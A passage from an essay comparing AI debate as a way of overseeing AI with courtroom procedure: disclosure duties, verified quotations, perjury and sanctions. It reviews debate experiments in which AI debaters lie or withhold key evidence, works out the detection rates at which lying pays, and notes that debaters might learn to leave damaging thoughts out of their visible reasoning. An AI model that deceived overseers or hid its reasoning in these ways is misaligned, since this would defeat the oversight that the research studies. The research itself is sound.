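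Fuller also thought that courts were unsuited to problems he called "polycentric", because every part of the solution changes every other part. In one of his examples, a Mrs Timken left a collection of paintings to two museums in equal shares. A museum that gets the Renoir may want the Cézanne less and the Bellows more, so there is no single issue for the two sides to argue about. In another, a court rules that a railway was negligent for not building an underpass at a particular crossing. If the other crossings are no different, the ruling implies that the railway should build underpasses along the whole line, and accidents during construction might kill more people than the underpasses save.

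AI debate has some advantage here, since a debater can bring up the other crossings whenever they matter, while a court hears mainly about the one in the lawsuit. But the 2018 game follows a single path through the possible arguments. It may work well for exposing one overlooked consequence, as in the railway case, but poorly for dividing the paintings, where the judge has to weigh many interacting consequences together.

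In the 1970s, the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker argued that disputes about truth and disputes about justice call for different procedures. If people disagree about a fact but all want to know the answer, a neutral third party should control both the investigation and the decision. If they disagree about who should get what, the parties should control how their own cases are presented, and someone else should only make the decision. Thibaut and Walker thought litigation was mostly of the second kind. In their experiments, people tended to see procedures as fairer when the parties had this control.

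Most of the questions that developers want AI debate to answer look like the first kind, for which Thibaut and Walker would not have recommended opposing advocates. But their advice assumes that a trustworthy investigator is available, and Michael and colleagues argued that AI developers don't have one. It also assumes that everyone wants the right answer. If training has given an AI system a reason to prefer a false answer, even a question of pure fact involves a conflict of interest.

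Nesson's theory concerns the public more than the parties. In The Evidence or the Event? (1985), he argued that courts need verdicts that people can accept as statements about what happened, rather than as bets on the evidence. This explains the hesitation over the prisoners in the yard, since the 96% describes the group and not what any particular prisoner did.

The following year, Nesson applied this to the case of John Lilley, a plaintiff who had refused to join the Agent Orange settlement. Lilley's job in Vietnam had been to empty drums of the herbicide into aircraft tanks, and he later died of leukaemia. A doctor who reviewed his exposure, symptoms and medical history concluded that dioxin was the cause, although no study had yet established that it causes cancer in humans. Nesson thought a jury should have been free to accept the doctor's opinion. He argued that a court, unlike a scientist,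 often can't wait for more studies, and that in law an outcome is "probable" if it best achieves a just and acceptable resolution.

The legal scholar Monroe Freedman values the adversary system because it protects the individual. In *Our Constitutionalized Adversary System*, he quotes law professors at the University of Havana who said that a revolutionary lawyer's first job was to find out whether the client was guilty and, if so, to seek the most rehabilitating punishment. That role might make sense if truth were all that mattered, but it leaves the accused with no one on their side.

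Some writers still hold that truth is the main aim of trials, subject to limits. Laudan took roughly this view, as did O'Keefe when he relied on Federal Rule 102. Similarly, medical researchers who refuse to experiment on people without their consent are still trying to find out whether a drug works. This view explains privilege and the exclusion of illegally obtained evidence well. It explains plea bargaining less well, because plea bargaining replaces the search for truth in most criminal cases instead of limiting it.

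### What the survival of trials can show

The fact that courts have used opposing advocates for centuries does not show that the method is reasonably good at finding the truth. Trial by battle also lasted for centuries, though it could end a dispute whether or not the right person won. English law did not formally abolish it until 1819, long after it had fallen out of use.

How strongly the survival of trials suggests that they are accurate depends on how likely they would have been to survive if they were inaccurate. Suppose, for illustration, that an accurate system has a 90% chance of lasting this long, and an inaccurate one that keeps the peace and protects defendants has an 80% chance. Someone who started out thinking the two equally likely should then put the chance that trials are accurate at about 53%. Inquisitorial courts have also lasted for centuries, so survival can't show that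 opposing advocates work better than a neutral investigator. Frankel pointed out that historians and doctors also have to establish facts but don't copy lawyers' methods.

A wrong verdict in court may still end a feud, give someone a hearing or restrain the police, but when an AI debate wrongly concludes that a program has no security flaw, the flaw is still there. If the public accepts that conclusion, matters get worse, because people will use the program. Developers might also use AI debate for questions about values or the division of resources, where a process that people regard as fair is worth something in itself. But the case for using AI debate to supervise AI systems depends on the judge getting the facts right.

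The reply is that jurors still try to find the truth, and researchers can study them separately from the rest of the court. If a judge excludes the murder weapon and the jury acquits a murderer, the jurors may have judged correctly on the evidence they heard. Their performance is what matters for AI debate. Researchers can measure it by staging trials about events whose facts they already know and asking jurors for a probability of guilt instead of a verdict, because the burden of proof can lead jurors to acquit someone they think is probably guilty.

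This reply is right, so evidence about jurors can bear on AI debate even if evidence about courts as a whole doesn't. But separating the two takes some care, because the burden of proof affects the arguments as well as the verdict. A defence lawyer only has to raise a reasonable doubt, and may never offer the jury a rival account of what happened. In most AI debate experiments, each debater has to defend an answer, so a mock trial is a closer match if both sides have to do the same.

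## Disclosure duties and verified quotations: what lets a judge check facts

Jurors can weigh only the evidence that reaches them. Someone has to find it, often in the other side's files, and someone has to show that it is genuine. American courts have legal powers for both finding and authenticating evidence. AI debate experiments authenticate evidence better than courts do, using software that makes a quotation impossible to forge. They mostly avoid the problem of finding it, because the experimenters give both debaters the same documents before the debate begins.

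### What a court can compel

At his trial for a 1958 murder in Maryland, John Brady admitted taking part in the crime but said his companion, Charles Boblit, had done the killing. Brady's lawyer had asked to see Boblit's statements. The prosecutors showed him several but withheld one in which Boblit admitted the killing, and Brady received a death sentence. In Brady v. Maryland (1963), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors deny a defendant due process if they withhold favourable evidence that is material to guilt or punishment, even if they act in good faith.

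Later decisions extended the duty to evidence that only the police have, and to cases where the defence never asked for it. They also defined evidence as material if there is a reasonable probability that disclosing it would have changed the result. Prosecutors must apply this test themselves, usually before trial, to evidence the defence has not seen. A prosecutor who is sure of the defendant's guilt may honestly believe that nothing in the file could change the result.

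In civil cases, by contrast, Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires each party to identify, without waiting for a request, the witnesses and documents it may use to support its own case. A party usually discloses damaging documents only if the opponent asks for them. It must then produce whatever is relevant and not privileged, as long as the effort is proportionate to what is at stake, and its own lawyers do the searching.

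Rule 37 lets the trial judge punish parties who withhold or destroy evidence. A party that fails to disclose a document generally can't use it later, and one that disobeys an order to produce evidence may have to pay the other side's costs or lose the case. If a party destroys electronic records to keep them from its opponent, the judge may tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable to that party. Courts can also subpoena records from people or companies outside the case, such as a bank or a telephone company.

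Federal Rule of Evidence 901 requires little proof that an exhibit is genuine. A party offering a photograph needs only enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find that it is what the party says it is, and the photographer's testimony will usually do. The opponent can still argue that the photograph is fake, and the jury decides. Rule 106 covers genuine extracts that mislead. If one side introduces part of a document, the other can insist that the jury also see any other part that it should in fairness consider at the same time.

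### How often disclosure fails

Nobody knows how often disclosure duties fail, because evidence that stays hidden can't be counted. *Government Misconduct and Convicting the Innocent* (National Registry of Exonerations, 2020) studied 2,400 Americans who were convicted and later cleared. Officials had concealed evidence favourable to the defendant in 44% of these cases. This figure can't be generalised to all prosecutions, because exonerations are rare and tend to involve serious crimes whose files someone spent years searching.

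Finding withheld evidence can depend on luck. New Orleans prosecutors had a laboratory report showing that the man who committed a robbery had type B blood. They never gave it to the lawyers for John Thompson, whose blood was type O, and a jury convicted him. His investigator found the report in 1999, when Thompson was about a month away from execution for a separate murder.

Willoughby, Jones and Antine (2010), in *Sanctions for E-Discovery Violations*, counted 401 federal civil cases before 2010 in which a party sought sanctions over electronic records, and 230 in which the court imposed them. Federal courts receive more than 200,000 civil cases a year. We can't tell from this count whether most parties comply or most violations never lead to a written ruling.

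### The unseen coin

AI debate also needs evidence that a debater can't make up. Irving and colleagues wanted to allow questions with too much material to show the judge, such as one about an enormous photograph of the sky, so they let debaters reveal small parts of the material. They added that this works only if a debater cannot lie about the part it reveals. If both debaters have seen a coin land but the judge hasn't, and they disagree about the result, argument alone can't help the judge decide who is right.

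Their experiment with handwritten digits met this condition because the debaters could reveal only real pixels. The judge was a program that had learned to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen pixels. When it saw six pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The improvement doesn't come from giving the judge two options instead of ten, because the experimenters ran a separate game for each of the nine false numerals and gave the liar the win if any of the nine lies succeeded.

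Most of the successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8, and Irving and colleagues thought the rules were probably the cause. Debaters could reveal only pixels that the pen had touched. A 5 is roughly an 8 with two gaps, and the honest debater could not point to the gaps. So genuine evidence can still mislead if the rules stop the honest side from showing what is missing, a problem Rule 106 addresses in court.

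Irving and colleagues also built a website for a game in which two people debate whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal only one pixel. If Alice falsely says that a spot is green, Bob can win by revealing it. If he doesn't, he in effect concedes that she is right. The judge can therefore believe many claims that nobody has checked. Irving and colleagues played only informally, but they found it extremely difficult to lie.

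This resembles the presumption about destroyed records, since in both cases the judge draws a conclusion from what one side fails to show. But the inference here depends on Bob being able to see the picture. If only Alice has seen it, his silence is no evidence for her claims, and a judge who treats it as an admission will reward her for inventing details.

### Hidden stories and verified quotations

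Michael and colleagues tested a version of this with text. Their 19 participants were the twelve student debaters, the student of Jewish legal reasoning and six members of the research team, all serving as both debaters and judges. The questions were about science-fiction stories averaging 27,700 characters, which the debaters had read and the judge had not. Earlier readers had mostly answered these questions wrong when given 45 seconds with the story, but all had answered correctly with unlimited time. Because the stories were fiction, judges could rarely guess the answer, and their starting estimate was between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates.

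In each round, a debater could write 750 characters, up to 250 of them in verified quotations, which the software certified as verbatim and highlighted for the judge. Together, the debaters could quote at most about 1.8% of an average story per round. The judge saw neither speech until both were ready, because liars often took longer to write theirs and the delay could have identified them.

After each round, the judge could ask questions, state a probability for each answer, and either stop or continue. A judge who continued t times and ended with probability p on the correct answer scored log₂(p) − 0.05t. The first term rewards judges for reporting what they believe. The second deducts about as much for each extra round as a judge gains by moving from 80% to 83% on the correct answer.

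Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The highest achievable accuracy was probably about 92.5%, since some questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct. By the end of a debate, the judge had seen about 3.5% of the story (under 1,000 characters). Consultants revealed 5.8%, so judges did better in debates with less evidence.

Michael and colleagues suggest that this is because nobody contradicts a consultant, so the judge has little reason to believe anything the consultant doesn't quote. In a debate, a claim becomes more credible when an opponent who has read the same story can't refute it, and the one-pixel game works the same way. The quotations matter partly because either debater could produce one.

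The ten-point difference is uncertain. Its p-value is 0.04, and the calculation treats the debates as independent, although some were about the same story or even the same question. Michael and colleagues also began collecting debates in February 2023 but developed the consultancy comparison only in June, and by then the group of participants had changed. They ran checks with partial controls, but a cleaner experiment would have randomly assigned people to the two formats from the start.

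When GPT-4 replaced the humans as debater and consultant, debate's advantage disappeared, and judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new material per round as the human debaters did. In its debates, 35% of the quoted text repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% in the human debates. Software that prevents forged quotations does little to help a debater that chooses the wrong passages to quote.

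Michael and colleagues also reviewed each wrong verdict in the human debates and consultancies, about 25 in each format, and recorded every cause they could find. In debates, the most common cause was that the honest debater failed to use important evidence (46% of wrong verdicts). In 38%, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater. In 29%, the dishonest debater exploited a false intuition. In 21%, a debater didn't respond to what the other had said. In two cases, the honest debater said something false and the opponent exposed it.

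Forgery was ruled out, so these errors came from choosing the wrong evidence or missing the right evidence. In consultancies, where only one side has the file, dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time, often by holding back the key evidence.

### Why earlier and later results differ

The first experiments of this kind found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a text wrote one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer, but the arguments did not make judges more accurate. The same group's *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) added a round of counter-arguments, and judges did about as well without the arguments as with them.

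Michael and colleagues point to several differences. In the 2022 experiments, judges could look at the text themselves for 90 seconds and may have learned more from it than from the arguments. They couldn't question the debaters, and the debaters knew the exchange would end before anyone could press them further. Any of these differences could explain the null results, and no experiment has varied them one at a time.

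In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) again hid the stories from the judges but used AI debaters with better prompts. They also had each debater draft up to 16 versions of an argument and submit the most persuasive. Human judges were right 60% of the time with no help, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. For AI judges, the figures were 48%, 54% and 76%. Unlike Michael and colleagues, they found that AI debaters could be good enough for debate to beat consultancy.

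Khan and colleagues also tested how much the quotations contributed, using GPT-4-Turbo as both debaters and judge. Without quotations, the judge became less accurate because the debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. The judge was much more accurate with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together, so adding arguments to genuine quotations mostly helped the debater who was lying. They kept the arguments because human readers find them more natural.

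This weakens the view that argument itself exposes lies. Much of the benefit in this task came from two opponents choosing which parts of a document the judge should see. The result may not carry over to questions where the extracts need explaining, as a patient's test results would. Khan and colleagues limit their findings to cases where debaters can give the judge verified evidence. Otherwise, they say, a liar could invent another version of the story, and the judge would have no way to tell.

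The same year, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared tasks with and without an article hidden from the judge. On tasks with a hidden article, all but the weakest AI judge answered more accurately with debate than unaided. But every judge did best when it could read the article itself, so developers should probably show the judge the source when they can.

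On mathematics, logic and general-knowledge questions with no article, the gains were small or absent. Debate helped GPT-3.5 as a judge, made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and hurt both the weakest judge and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the Google model that also played the debaters. Debate still beat consultancy throughout, but Kenton and colleagues warn that consultancy was easy to beat because their consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. They also suspect that their judges had little training in judging debates and plenty in answering questions directly, which would make debate look worse than it is.

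In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael called the lack of positive results on such questions "a little bit disappointing" and said the field needed more evidence.

### Tests with nothing to quote

Carro and colleagues provided some of that evidence in 2026. They chose scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic airliners and mirror life, which would be built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules. Human judges picked one of two statements, read a debate, and picked again. The debate was not based on a source text, so the judges had only the debaters' word for the facts.

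With debate, the judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The starting figure is below 50% partly because the researchers made sure that about half the judges began with a mistaken view of the topic. With a single expert, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change. So debate can help people even without verified quotations. But 57.6% is not much better than guessing, and it is well below the 84% and 88% in the hidden-story experiments. Those experiments used different questions and judges, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the missing quotations.

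AI judges gave mixed results. When they weren't told what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* used programming problems and visual logic puzzles, where the judge could see both the problem and the proposed solution. One model proposed a solution, and a second model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it. Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models, by about 7 to 16 points on a measure that weighs right and wrong solutions equally. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's claims instead of checking them.

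The programming cases suggest why a hidden text isn't always necessary. When a critic names an input that makes a program fail, the judge already has the program and can work through it on that input, so the critic doesn't have to prove that it is telling the truth. Carro and colleagues' judges had no such evidence to check. If one debater said that airlines once flew passengers at supersonic speeds and the other denied it, the judge couldn't settle the matter by reading the two speeches more carefully.

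### What could replace a certified story

In the hidden-story experiments, the events are whatever the text describes, so a verified quotation that the captain survived establishes that he did. Few real questions can be settled this way. A verified quotation from a website shows only that the website contains those words. The page may be wrong, or someone may have put it there to win the argument. Courts have rules against some second-hand statements for a similar reason, since a letter can be authentic and still contain a lie.

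Michael and colleagues expect debates on open-ended questions to need links to web sources, and debates about programs to need software that runs the programs. Running a program gives evidence that is hard to forge, provided it runs on the judge's own computer. It also favours the side looking for a flaw, because one failing input proves that a program has a bug, but even a thousand successful ones don't prove that it has none. The tests can also be wrong. While preparing *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the researchers found from debate transcripts that some tests in an existing programming benchmark did not match the tasks they were meant to check.

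For unsettled scientific questions, Michael and colleagues suggest that debaters could propose experiments for the judges to run. Experiments are slow and expensive, but the one-pixel game suggests that the judge may not need to run many, because debaters have a reason not to make claims they expect an experiment to refute. This deterrent fails when neither debater knows how the experiment would turn out, and that uncertainty is often the reason to run it.

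### A duty to hand over damaging material

These substitutes all make evidence harder to fake, but none of them forces a debater to reveal evidence that would hurt its case. In the hidden-story experiments, this didn't matter, because the opponent had the whole story and could quote the damaging passage. In effect, the experimenters had completed discovery before the debate started. An experiment closer to litigation would give each debater documents that the other had never seen, and compare verdicts with and without a rule requiring debaters to share them.

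Developers could enforce a disclosure rule far more reliably than courts do. If Alice searches the web or opens a file during a debate, the software can record it and send Bob a copy. Bob would not depend on Alice to decide what is material, whereas defendants depend on prosecutors to do so. However, experiments with AI debaters, including those by Khan and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues, have generally given each debater room for private reasoning that the opponent cannot see. Disclosing that reasoning might expose some lies, but training under that rule would probably also teach debaters to leave damaging thoughts out of it, much as lawyers advise clients to be careful what they put in emails.

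A more ambitious idea would let debaters examine each other's internals. Irving and colleagues suggested giving each debater the other's activations, the numbers a neural network computes while producing its output. They thought this would make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger has described a version in which debaters also get transparency tools, software for working out what a network is computing. A debater could then win by finding signs of deception in its opponent and showing them to the judge. Courts can't order anything similar because a witness's brain is not open to inspection.

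Having debaters inspect each other's networks for signs of deception faces serious obstacles. Debaters would need practice at catching deception, and the obvious way to provide it is to train deceptive models, which developers are trying to avoid. A debater that has to defend an answer it doesn't believe may also show signs of deception when it is only following the rules. A human judge can't read activations, so if Alice says that a pattern in Bob's network means he is lying, and Bob says it means something else, the judge can't tell who is right, as with the unseen coin, unless there is an independent reason to trust the tool.

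### Do two copies already know the same things?

Michael and colleagues suggest addressing unequal resources by using copies of one model on both sides. This may also seem to make a disclosure duty unnecessary. If Alice and Bob have the same training and documents, Alice has no secret file, and Bob has an incentive to mention whatever she leaves out because he wins when she loses.

This holds for a debate over a fixed set of documents, but less well when the debaters can act for themselves. Two copies stop knowing the same things as soon as one of them reads a page that the other hasn't, or spends an hour working out a misleading argument. Shared logs would fix the first problem, but the second is harder to fix because Bob would have to find the flaw in an argument that Alice had prepared and he had only just seen.

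Debaters with the same information also may not use it equally well. The human debaters in Michael and colleagues' experiment had the entire story, but failure to use important evidence still contributed to nearly half of the wrong verdicts. Khan and colleagues found that their human judges most often made mistakes because the debater with the right answer argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations.

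Shared knowledge doesn't give the judge anything to check either, even when both debaters saw the coin. Khan and colleagues mention a further problem, which is that a model may know things from its training that it can't trace to any document. Bob may then be certain that Alice is wrong about an obscure chemical reaction but have only his word to offer as evidence.

Copies of the same model also lack the same information. If the question is whether a drug is safe and the manufacturer never published its worst trial, neither debater knows the result. A court hearing a lawsuit about the drug could order the company to produce the records and penalise it for destroying them. An AI debate has no such power over the company, even if both debaters are honest.

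## Perjury, professional discipline and reputation: what keeps human advocates honest

Good evidence does little for a fact-finder if people can lie about it freely. A witness who lies in court can go to prison, and a lawyer who lies can lose the right to practise, while a debater in an AI debate usually risks only losing. Prosecutors charge very few people with lying in court, which narrows the difference, but a rare penalty can still deter lying if it is severe enough.

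### Different rules for witnesses and lawyers

The main federal perjury law makes it a crime for a witness under oath to wilfully state something material that the witness does not believe, with a maximum sentence of five years. The Congressional Research Service (2024) calls the oath the "hallmark" of the federal perjury laws. One of these laws makes it a crime to persuade someone else to commit perjury.

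A misleading answer is not perjury if it is literally true. At a bankruptcy hearing, a lawyer asked the film producer Samuel Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston replied that his company had once had one in Zurich. That was true, but he had also kept a personal account in Geneva for years. In Bronston v. United States (1973), the Supreme Court overturned his perjury conviction, reasoning that the questioner should have noticed the evasion and asked again.

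Lawyers do not testify, and the general federal law against lying to the government does not cover what they tell a judge on a client's behalf, as the Congressional Research Service explains. Professional rules partly fill the gap. States adopt the American Bar Association's model rules with changes. Nebraska's version of Model Rule 3.3, *Candor toward the tribunal*, forbids lawyers to knowingly state a false fact or offer evidence they know to be false. Lawyers who discover that their own witness has lied about something material must correct it. If nothing else works, they must tell the court, even if this reveals a client's secret.

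Lawyers may still argue for a conclusion they think is false. A defence lawyer who believes the client is guilty can tell the jury that the prosecution hasn't proved its case. Model Rule 3.4 forbids the lawyer from adding a personal opinion that the client is innocent and from falsifying evidence.

Rule 3.3 depends heavily on the word "knowingly". A lawyer who only suspects that evidence is false may offer it, and must let a criminal defendant testify unless the lawyer knows the defendant will lie. This gives lawyers a reason not to ask their clients too many questions, although under the Nebraska comments a lawyer cannot ignore an obvious falsehood.

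Federal Civil Rule 11 is stricter about carelessness. A lawyer who signs a court filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its factual claims have or are likely to have support and that its legal arguments are at least defensible. A trial judge can sanction a lawyer who didn't check.

A lawyer's duty of candour also grows when the other side is absent. A lawyer who asks for an emergency order without the other side present must, under Rule 3.3, disclose every known material fact the judge needs, including the damaging ones. Courts therefore treat an opponent and a duty of candour as partial substitutes, but consultancy, in which a single AI argues its case to a judge, has neither.

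### A client who planned to lie

In *Nix v. Whiteside* (1986), the US Supreme Court considered a lawyer who had stopped his client from lying to the jury. The client, Whiteside, had stabbed Calvin Love to death during an argument over marijuana. He told his lawyer, Gary Robinson, that he had believed Love was reaching for a gun but had not seen one. About a week before the trial, he said for the first time that he had seen something "metallic" in Love's hand. When Robinson asked about this, Whiteside said, "If I don't say I saw a gun, I'm dead."

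Robinson told Whiteside that the planned testimony would be perjury, and unnecessary too, because self-defence required only a reasonable belief that he was in danger. Robinson warned that he would tell the court if Whiteside gave it anyway. Whiteside left it out and admitted under cross-examination that he had not seen a gun. The jury convicted him of second-degree murder.

Whiteside argued that Robinson's threat had denied him effective legal help. All nine justices rejected the claim, but four declined to endorse a general duty to report clients who plan to lie. Justice Blackmun wrote that the right response might depend on how certain the lawyer was. Justice Stevens added that an honest witness can remember a detail late.

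The rule worked here because someone who knew about the planned lie had different incentives from the person who wanted to tell it. Whiteside faced prison, while Robinson had a career and future clients to think about. In AI debate, the same system usually chooses the argument, makes it and is rewarded for it. Developers could add a second model to screen a debater's statements, but if they rewarded that model for the debater's wins, it would have the same incentive to approve lies.

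### Invented citations

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a passenger's injury suit against an airline, a federal trial judge in the Southern District of New York sanctioned the plaintiff's lawyers over a brief that cited cases invented by ChatGPT. The lawyers had made matters worse by standing by the research, and they began to admit the truth only after the judge ordered one of them to explain why he should not be sanctioned (ABA Journal, *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*).

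The Southern District of New York imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 on the two lawyers and their firm. They also had to write to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion and enclose a copy of it. Rule 11 limits sanctions to what is enough to deter the offenders and others like them from doing the same thing.

Others have since done the same many times. The French legal scholar Damien Charlotin keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, roughly 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026, it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them American, according to the legal technology company Vaquill AI (2026). That is about five new cases a day since the start of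 the year.

Penalties for false citations vary a good deal. In the decisions that Charlotin listed for late April and early May 2026, the most common outcome was a warning, often to someone without a lawyer. Most American fines were between $1,000 and about $8,000. The Alabama Supreme Court imposed a $17,200 penalty, restricted a lawyer's future filings and referred the lawyer to the bar for possible discipline. Georgia's Supreme Court suspended a prosecutor from appearing before it for six months. Charlotin's database also lists the trial judge in that case as a source of the false citations, and the Supreme Court threw out the judge's order. American Legal Blogger (2026) reported that American penalties totaled more than $145,000 in the first quarter of 2026.

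This growth doesn't show that sanctions fail to deter lying. More people now use AI to write court filings, and judges have learned to look for invented cases. Lawyers were involved in only 496 of the 1,598 cases that American Legal Blogger counted by June, and people who represent themselves have no licence to lose. Most importantly, many of these false statements were not lies. Riana Pfefferkorn, who has studied which lawyers file such briefs, says the familiar news story is about a lawyer "unwittingly" citing cases that don't exist. That lawyer never decided to deceive anyone, though a fine may persuade them to check next time.

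Paying for a specialist product does not remove the risk either. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study by Varun Magesh and colleagues in which AI legal research tools gave false information 17–33% of the time. It also describes a new state court rule that requires people filing documents to verify that the authorities they cite exist. AI debate can handle this problem better than courts do, because software can reject a citation to a nonexistent source before the judge sees it, as already happens with verified quotations.

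### How rarely prosecutors charge perjury

The US Department of Justice's archived manual, *Perjury And False Declarations Before Grand Jury Or Court*, passes on a recommendation that offenders be "vigorously prosecuted". In the year to September 2025, federal prosecutors brought cases against 79,029 defendants, but U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts–Criminal Defendants Commenced* lists only ten of those cases under perjury. Over five years, the total was 56 out of about 357,000, or one in 6,400. Prosecutions appear similarly rare in fiscal year 2026. *Perjury generally*, from TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University, records two under the main perjury law from October 2025 to May 2026.

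We can't calculate from these figures what share of lying witnesses face charges, because nobody knows how many witnesses lie. The figures also leave out state courts, which hold most American trials. Perjury is hard to prove because a prosecutor must show both that the statement was false and that the witness didn't believe it.

Courts can punish some lies without a separate prosecution. Under the federal sentencing guidelines, a judge can increase a convicted defendant's sentence for obstructing justice, which includes lying at trial and other acts such as threatening witnesses. For a first offender facing 51 to 63 months, the usual increase raises the recommended range to 63 to 78 months. Judges applied the obstruction increase to 1,355 people in fiscal year 2025, about 2.2% of those sentenced, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Individuals Sentenced Under Each Chapter Two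 Guideline*, while the perjury guideline applied to 18.

The obstruction increase applies only after a conviction, which weakens it as a deterrent. A defendant whose lies win an acquittal escapes it. A prosecutor could still charge that defendant with perjury but, judging by the figures, few do.

### Lawyers with a name to protect

A lawyer who never faces a disciplinary hearing can still get a bad reputation. In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), the legal scholar Marc Galanter distinguished "one-shotters", such as a divorcing spouse or an accident victim, from "repeat players", such as an insurance company. A repeat player can accept a loss in one case to protect its position in later ones. Its threats and promises are also more credible, because failing to carry them out would hurt it in future dealings.

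This kind of reputation need not make anyone honest. An insurer may profit from a reputation for fighting every claim to the end. Galanter also pointed out that lawyers are often repeat players when their clients are not. A defence lawyer who deals with the same prosecutors every week has a reason to keep promises to them, but may be tempted to go easy on them at a client's expense.

Ronald Gilson and Robert Mnookin explained in *Disputing Through Agents* (1994) how a reputation for cooperating could help clients. Suppose a divorcing couple has $100,000 to divide. If both are open about their finances, legal costs take $10,000 and each gets $45,000. If both hide assets, costs take $30,000 and each gets $35,000. If only one hides assets, costs take $20,000, that spouse gets $60,000 and the other gets $20,000. Each spouse gains by hiding assets whatever the other does, but both are better off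 if neither hides assets than if both do.

Divorcing spouses may never face each other in court again, so neither has much reason to trust the other, but their lawyers will have other cases. If both spouses hire lawyers known for cooperating, each can expect the other side to be open, because a lawyer who cheats for one client loses future clients who want a cooperative lawyer. This works only if other lawyers can recognise cheating and spread the word, and if no client is worth more to the lawyer than that reputation. Gilson and Mnookin thought these conditions were easier to meet in family law than in large commercial disputes.

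### When lying pays

A simple calculation shows how much an outside penalty can change. Suppose an advocate who argues honestly wins 40% of the time. A lie wins 70% of the time if nobody detects it, and never wins if someone does. If the chance of detection is d, a liar wins with probability 0.7(1 − d). When losing is the only penalty, lying pays if

0.7(1 − d) > 0.4,

which means that d is below 3/7, or about 43%. At a detection rate of 30%, for example, a liar wins 49% of the time.

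Now suppose that a detected liar also suffers an outside penalty as bad as giving up five wins, such as a suspended licence. Lying then pays only if

0.7(1 − d) − 5d > 0.4,

which means that d is below about 5%. The outside penalty therefore makes honesty the better choice even if 90% of lies go undetected.

If courts punish only some of the lies they detect, this calculation should use the average penalty. A prison sentence as bad as losing 500 wins, imposed on one detected liar in a hundred, has the same average as a certain penalty of five wins. In theory, perjury law could therefore deter witnesses even though prosecutors rarely use it. But people may not respond to the average penalty, since criminologists have generally found that the chance of getting caught influences behaviour more than the length of the sentence does.

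The temptation to lie also depends on how strong the honest case is. An advocate who could win 60% of the time honestly gains by lying only if the detection rate is below about 14%, assuming no outside penalty. A debater with a false answer to defend may have almost no honest way to win. If honest play never wins, lying is the better strategy at any detection rate below 100%, or below about 12% with the penalty of five wins. In experiments with assigned sides, a large enough penalty would therefore push the debater with the false answer towards conceding, which would end the debate but also reveal the answer to the judge.

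### What a debater has to lose

An AI debater has no licence, income or liberty to lose, so any penalty has to come from the rules of the debate. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to punish exposed deception even when the result did not answer the original question. The answer from that debate might be useless, but the penalty was meant to discourage lies in later ones.

Without the rule that a detected lie means automatic defeat, a judge may overlook the lie because the rest of the liar's case is good. If debaters caught lying still win 20% of the time, lying raises their chance of winning whenever the detection rate is below 60%. Automatic defeat lowers that threshold to 43%. It can't lower the threshold further, because a debater has nothing to lose beyond the debate.

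Automatic defeat also makes it riskier to lie in front of an informed opponent, so that opponent's silence is stronger evidence for a claim, as in the one-pixel photograph game.

Michael and colleagues nevertheless dropped automatic defeat for their debates about hidden stories. Even a skilled, honest debater could misread the story, and judges couldn't always tell whether someone had lied. The researchers also wanted to see what norms would develop, so they just asked judges how likely each answer was to be correct.

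Judges usually turned strongly against a debater they caught in an obvious lie, although nobody had told them to. Some of their mistakes support the decision to allow leniency. In some debates, the dishonest debater convinced the judge that the honest one had lied. In at least one, the debater with the right answer lied deliberately, thinking it would help.

The scoring rule may have discouraged lies as well. Each debater received log₂(p), where p was the final probability the judge gave to that debater's answer, and competed for the best average score. Suppose that honest arguments leave p at 40%, an undetected lie raises it to 70%, and a detected lie reduces it to 1%. The scores are about −1.3, −0.5 and −6.6, so lying improves the expected score only if the detection rate is below about 13%. If a detected lie reduces p only to 20%, the threshold rises to about 45%. A graded score can therefore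 penalize a detected lie much more than an ordinary defeat, but only if the judge reacts strongly to the lie.

Irving and colleagues had suggested graded scores for a related reason. A Go player who is behind may start a risky fight, because losing by a lot is no worse than losing by a little. A losing debater may lie for the same reason. Suppose the judge can award Alice any score from −1 to 1, and her opponent gets the negative of that score. Alice would get −0.2 by staying honest. A lie has a 40% chance of getting her 0.1, and otherwise gets her −0.9. If only winning counts, she should lie, since she will lose if she is honest. If the score counts, she should stay honest, because lying would get her −0.5 on average, which is worse than −0.2.

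### Why repeated debates don't create a reputation

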